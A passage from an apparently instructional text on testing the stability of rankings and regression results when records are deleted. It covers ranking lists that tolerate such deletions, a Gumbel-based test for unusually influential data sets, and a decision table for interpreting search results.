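The list may need few extra items. In each of 100 trials, Liang and colleagues took 1,000 random users from a Netflix dataset, ranked 17,770 films by a slightly adjusted average rating, and deleted the users one at a time. With an ordinary top 20, an average of 12% of deletions changed which films were listed, and in the worst trial 85% did. With a tolerance of 0.01, the lists grew to an average of 21.2 films, and the lists before and after a deletion had fewer than 20 films in common for only 0.9% of deletions on average and 3.8% in the worst trial.

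Liang and colleagues prove that no method returns exactly k items more often than theirs if it has the same guarantee, always includes the usual top k and treats all items alike. They also offer a version for complete rankings, which returns several possible orders when the scores are too close to decide. In a simulation with five items, this version returned an average of 1.76 orders and reduced the share of deletions where the outputs before and after had no order in common from 17.6% to 1.6%.

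The guarantee requires scores that change very little when one record is deleted. Bagging, which averages many models trained on random samples of the data, can achieve this for any method with bounded scores, but it multiplies the training time. The proof covers deleting one record at a time, so a tester still has to search for groups of records whose deletion does damage.

### Whether a find is unusual

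The most influential records in any dataset will have more influence than typical ones because the search selects them for it, so a large effect may be alarming or may be what ordinary data would produce. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) provides a test for distinguishing these cases in linear regression. It compares the observed influence with the distribution of the maximum influence expected from ordinary sampling variation.

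The test has three steps:

1. Choose the shape of the distribution. A Gumbel distribution suits data without extreme values, or sets that grow slowly as the dataset grows. A Fréchet distribution, which allows much larger maximums, suits sets of fixed size in data with extreme values.
2. Leave out the suspicious records, divide the rest into blocks, and find the most influential set in each block. Use these maximums to estimate the distribution's location a and scale b, correcting a Gumbel location for the smaller size of the blocks.
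3. Calculate the probability of a maximum at least as large as the observed influence Δ.

For a Gumbel distribution, that probability is

p = 1 − exp(−exp(−(Δ − a)/b))

Konrad and Kuschnig applied the test to a disputed finding that rugged terrain helps African economies but hinders development elsewhere. Removing the Seychelles and Rwanda changes the estimate by 0.070. With location a = 0.028 and scale b = 0.006, this change is seven scale units above the location, and p is about 0.001. Removing the Seychelles and Lesotho changes the estimate by 0.046, which is not unusual for that pair (a = 0.036, b = 0.007, p about 0.2). The Seychelles on their own have excessive influence, with p below 0.001.

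A coefficient can change sign even when the data are not unusual. In a dataset of 20,800 law students, removing 77 records turned a negative coefficient significantly positive, but the test found this change to be within the range of ordinary variation. Removing a different set of 17 records left the sign unchanged, yet the test found their influence excessive (p = 0.019).

An ordinary p-value means that the conclusion's weakness probably comes from too little evidence rather than a few strange records. The conclusion is still not safe, since 77 of the 20,800 records can reverse it. A small p-value is a reason to look at the records themselves. In the full set of sparrow measurements, one bird with excessive influence had head and leg measurements that would look normal if they were swapped, so someone may have entered them in the wrong columns.

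Konrad and Kuschnig recommend removing such records only if they are errors or irrelevant to the question, and reporting results with and without them. Their test assumes the explanatory variables and residuals are independent, and its p-values depend on how well the search finds the most influential set in each block. A tester who tries several sets or coefficients also has to correct for multiple tests.

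For a recommender, a tester can make a rougher comparison by running the same search on earlier snapshots of the data. If nothing has really changed, today's largest effect has about a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the largest effect from each of 20 earlier snapshots. With 100 retrainings per snapshot, the comparison takes about 67 hours. Snapshots taken close together share most of their ratings, so the tester should space them out.

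### Choosing the next step

| Result | Reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Guided search finds far more failures than matched random search | The system is unstable and the guide is useful | Retest the finds with new seeds, then group them by cause |
| Both find failures at similar rates | Damaging changes are common, or retraining noise is high | Measure the noise; use random search if the failures are real |
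| Only random search finds failures | The guide is looking in the wrong places | Try another surrogate |
| Neither finds failures, and the search misses a known weakness | The test says little about the system | Improve the search before testing again |
| Neither finds failures, but the search finds a known weakness | Similar weaknesses are less likely, but others may remain | Report the budget and largest effect; seek a certificate if the model is a linear regression |
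| A few records reverse a regression result, with ordinary influence | The evidence is thin | Report the result as fragile and collect more data |
| A few records have excessive influence | They may be errors or a distinct group | Inspect them and report results with and without them |
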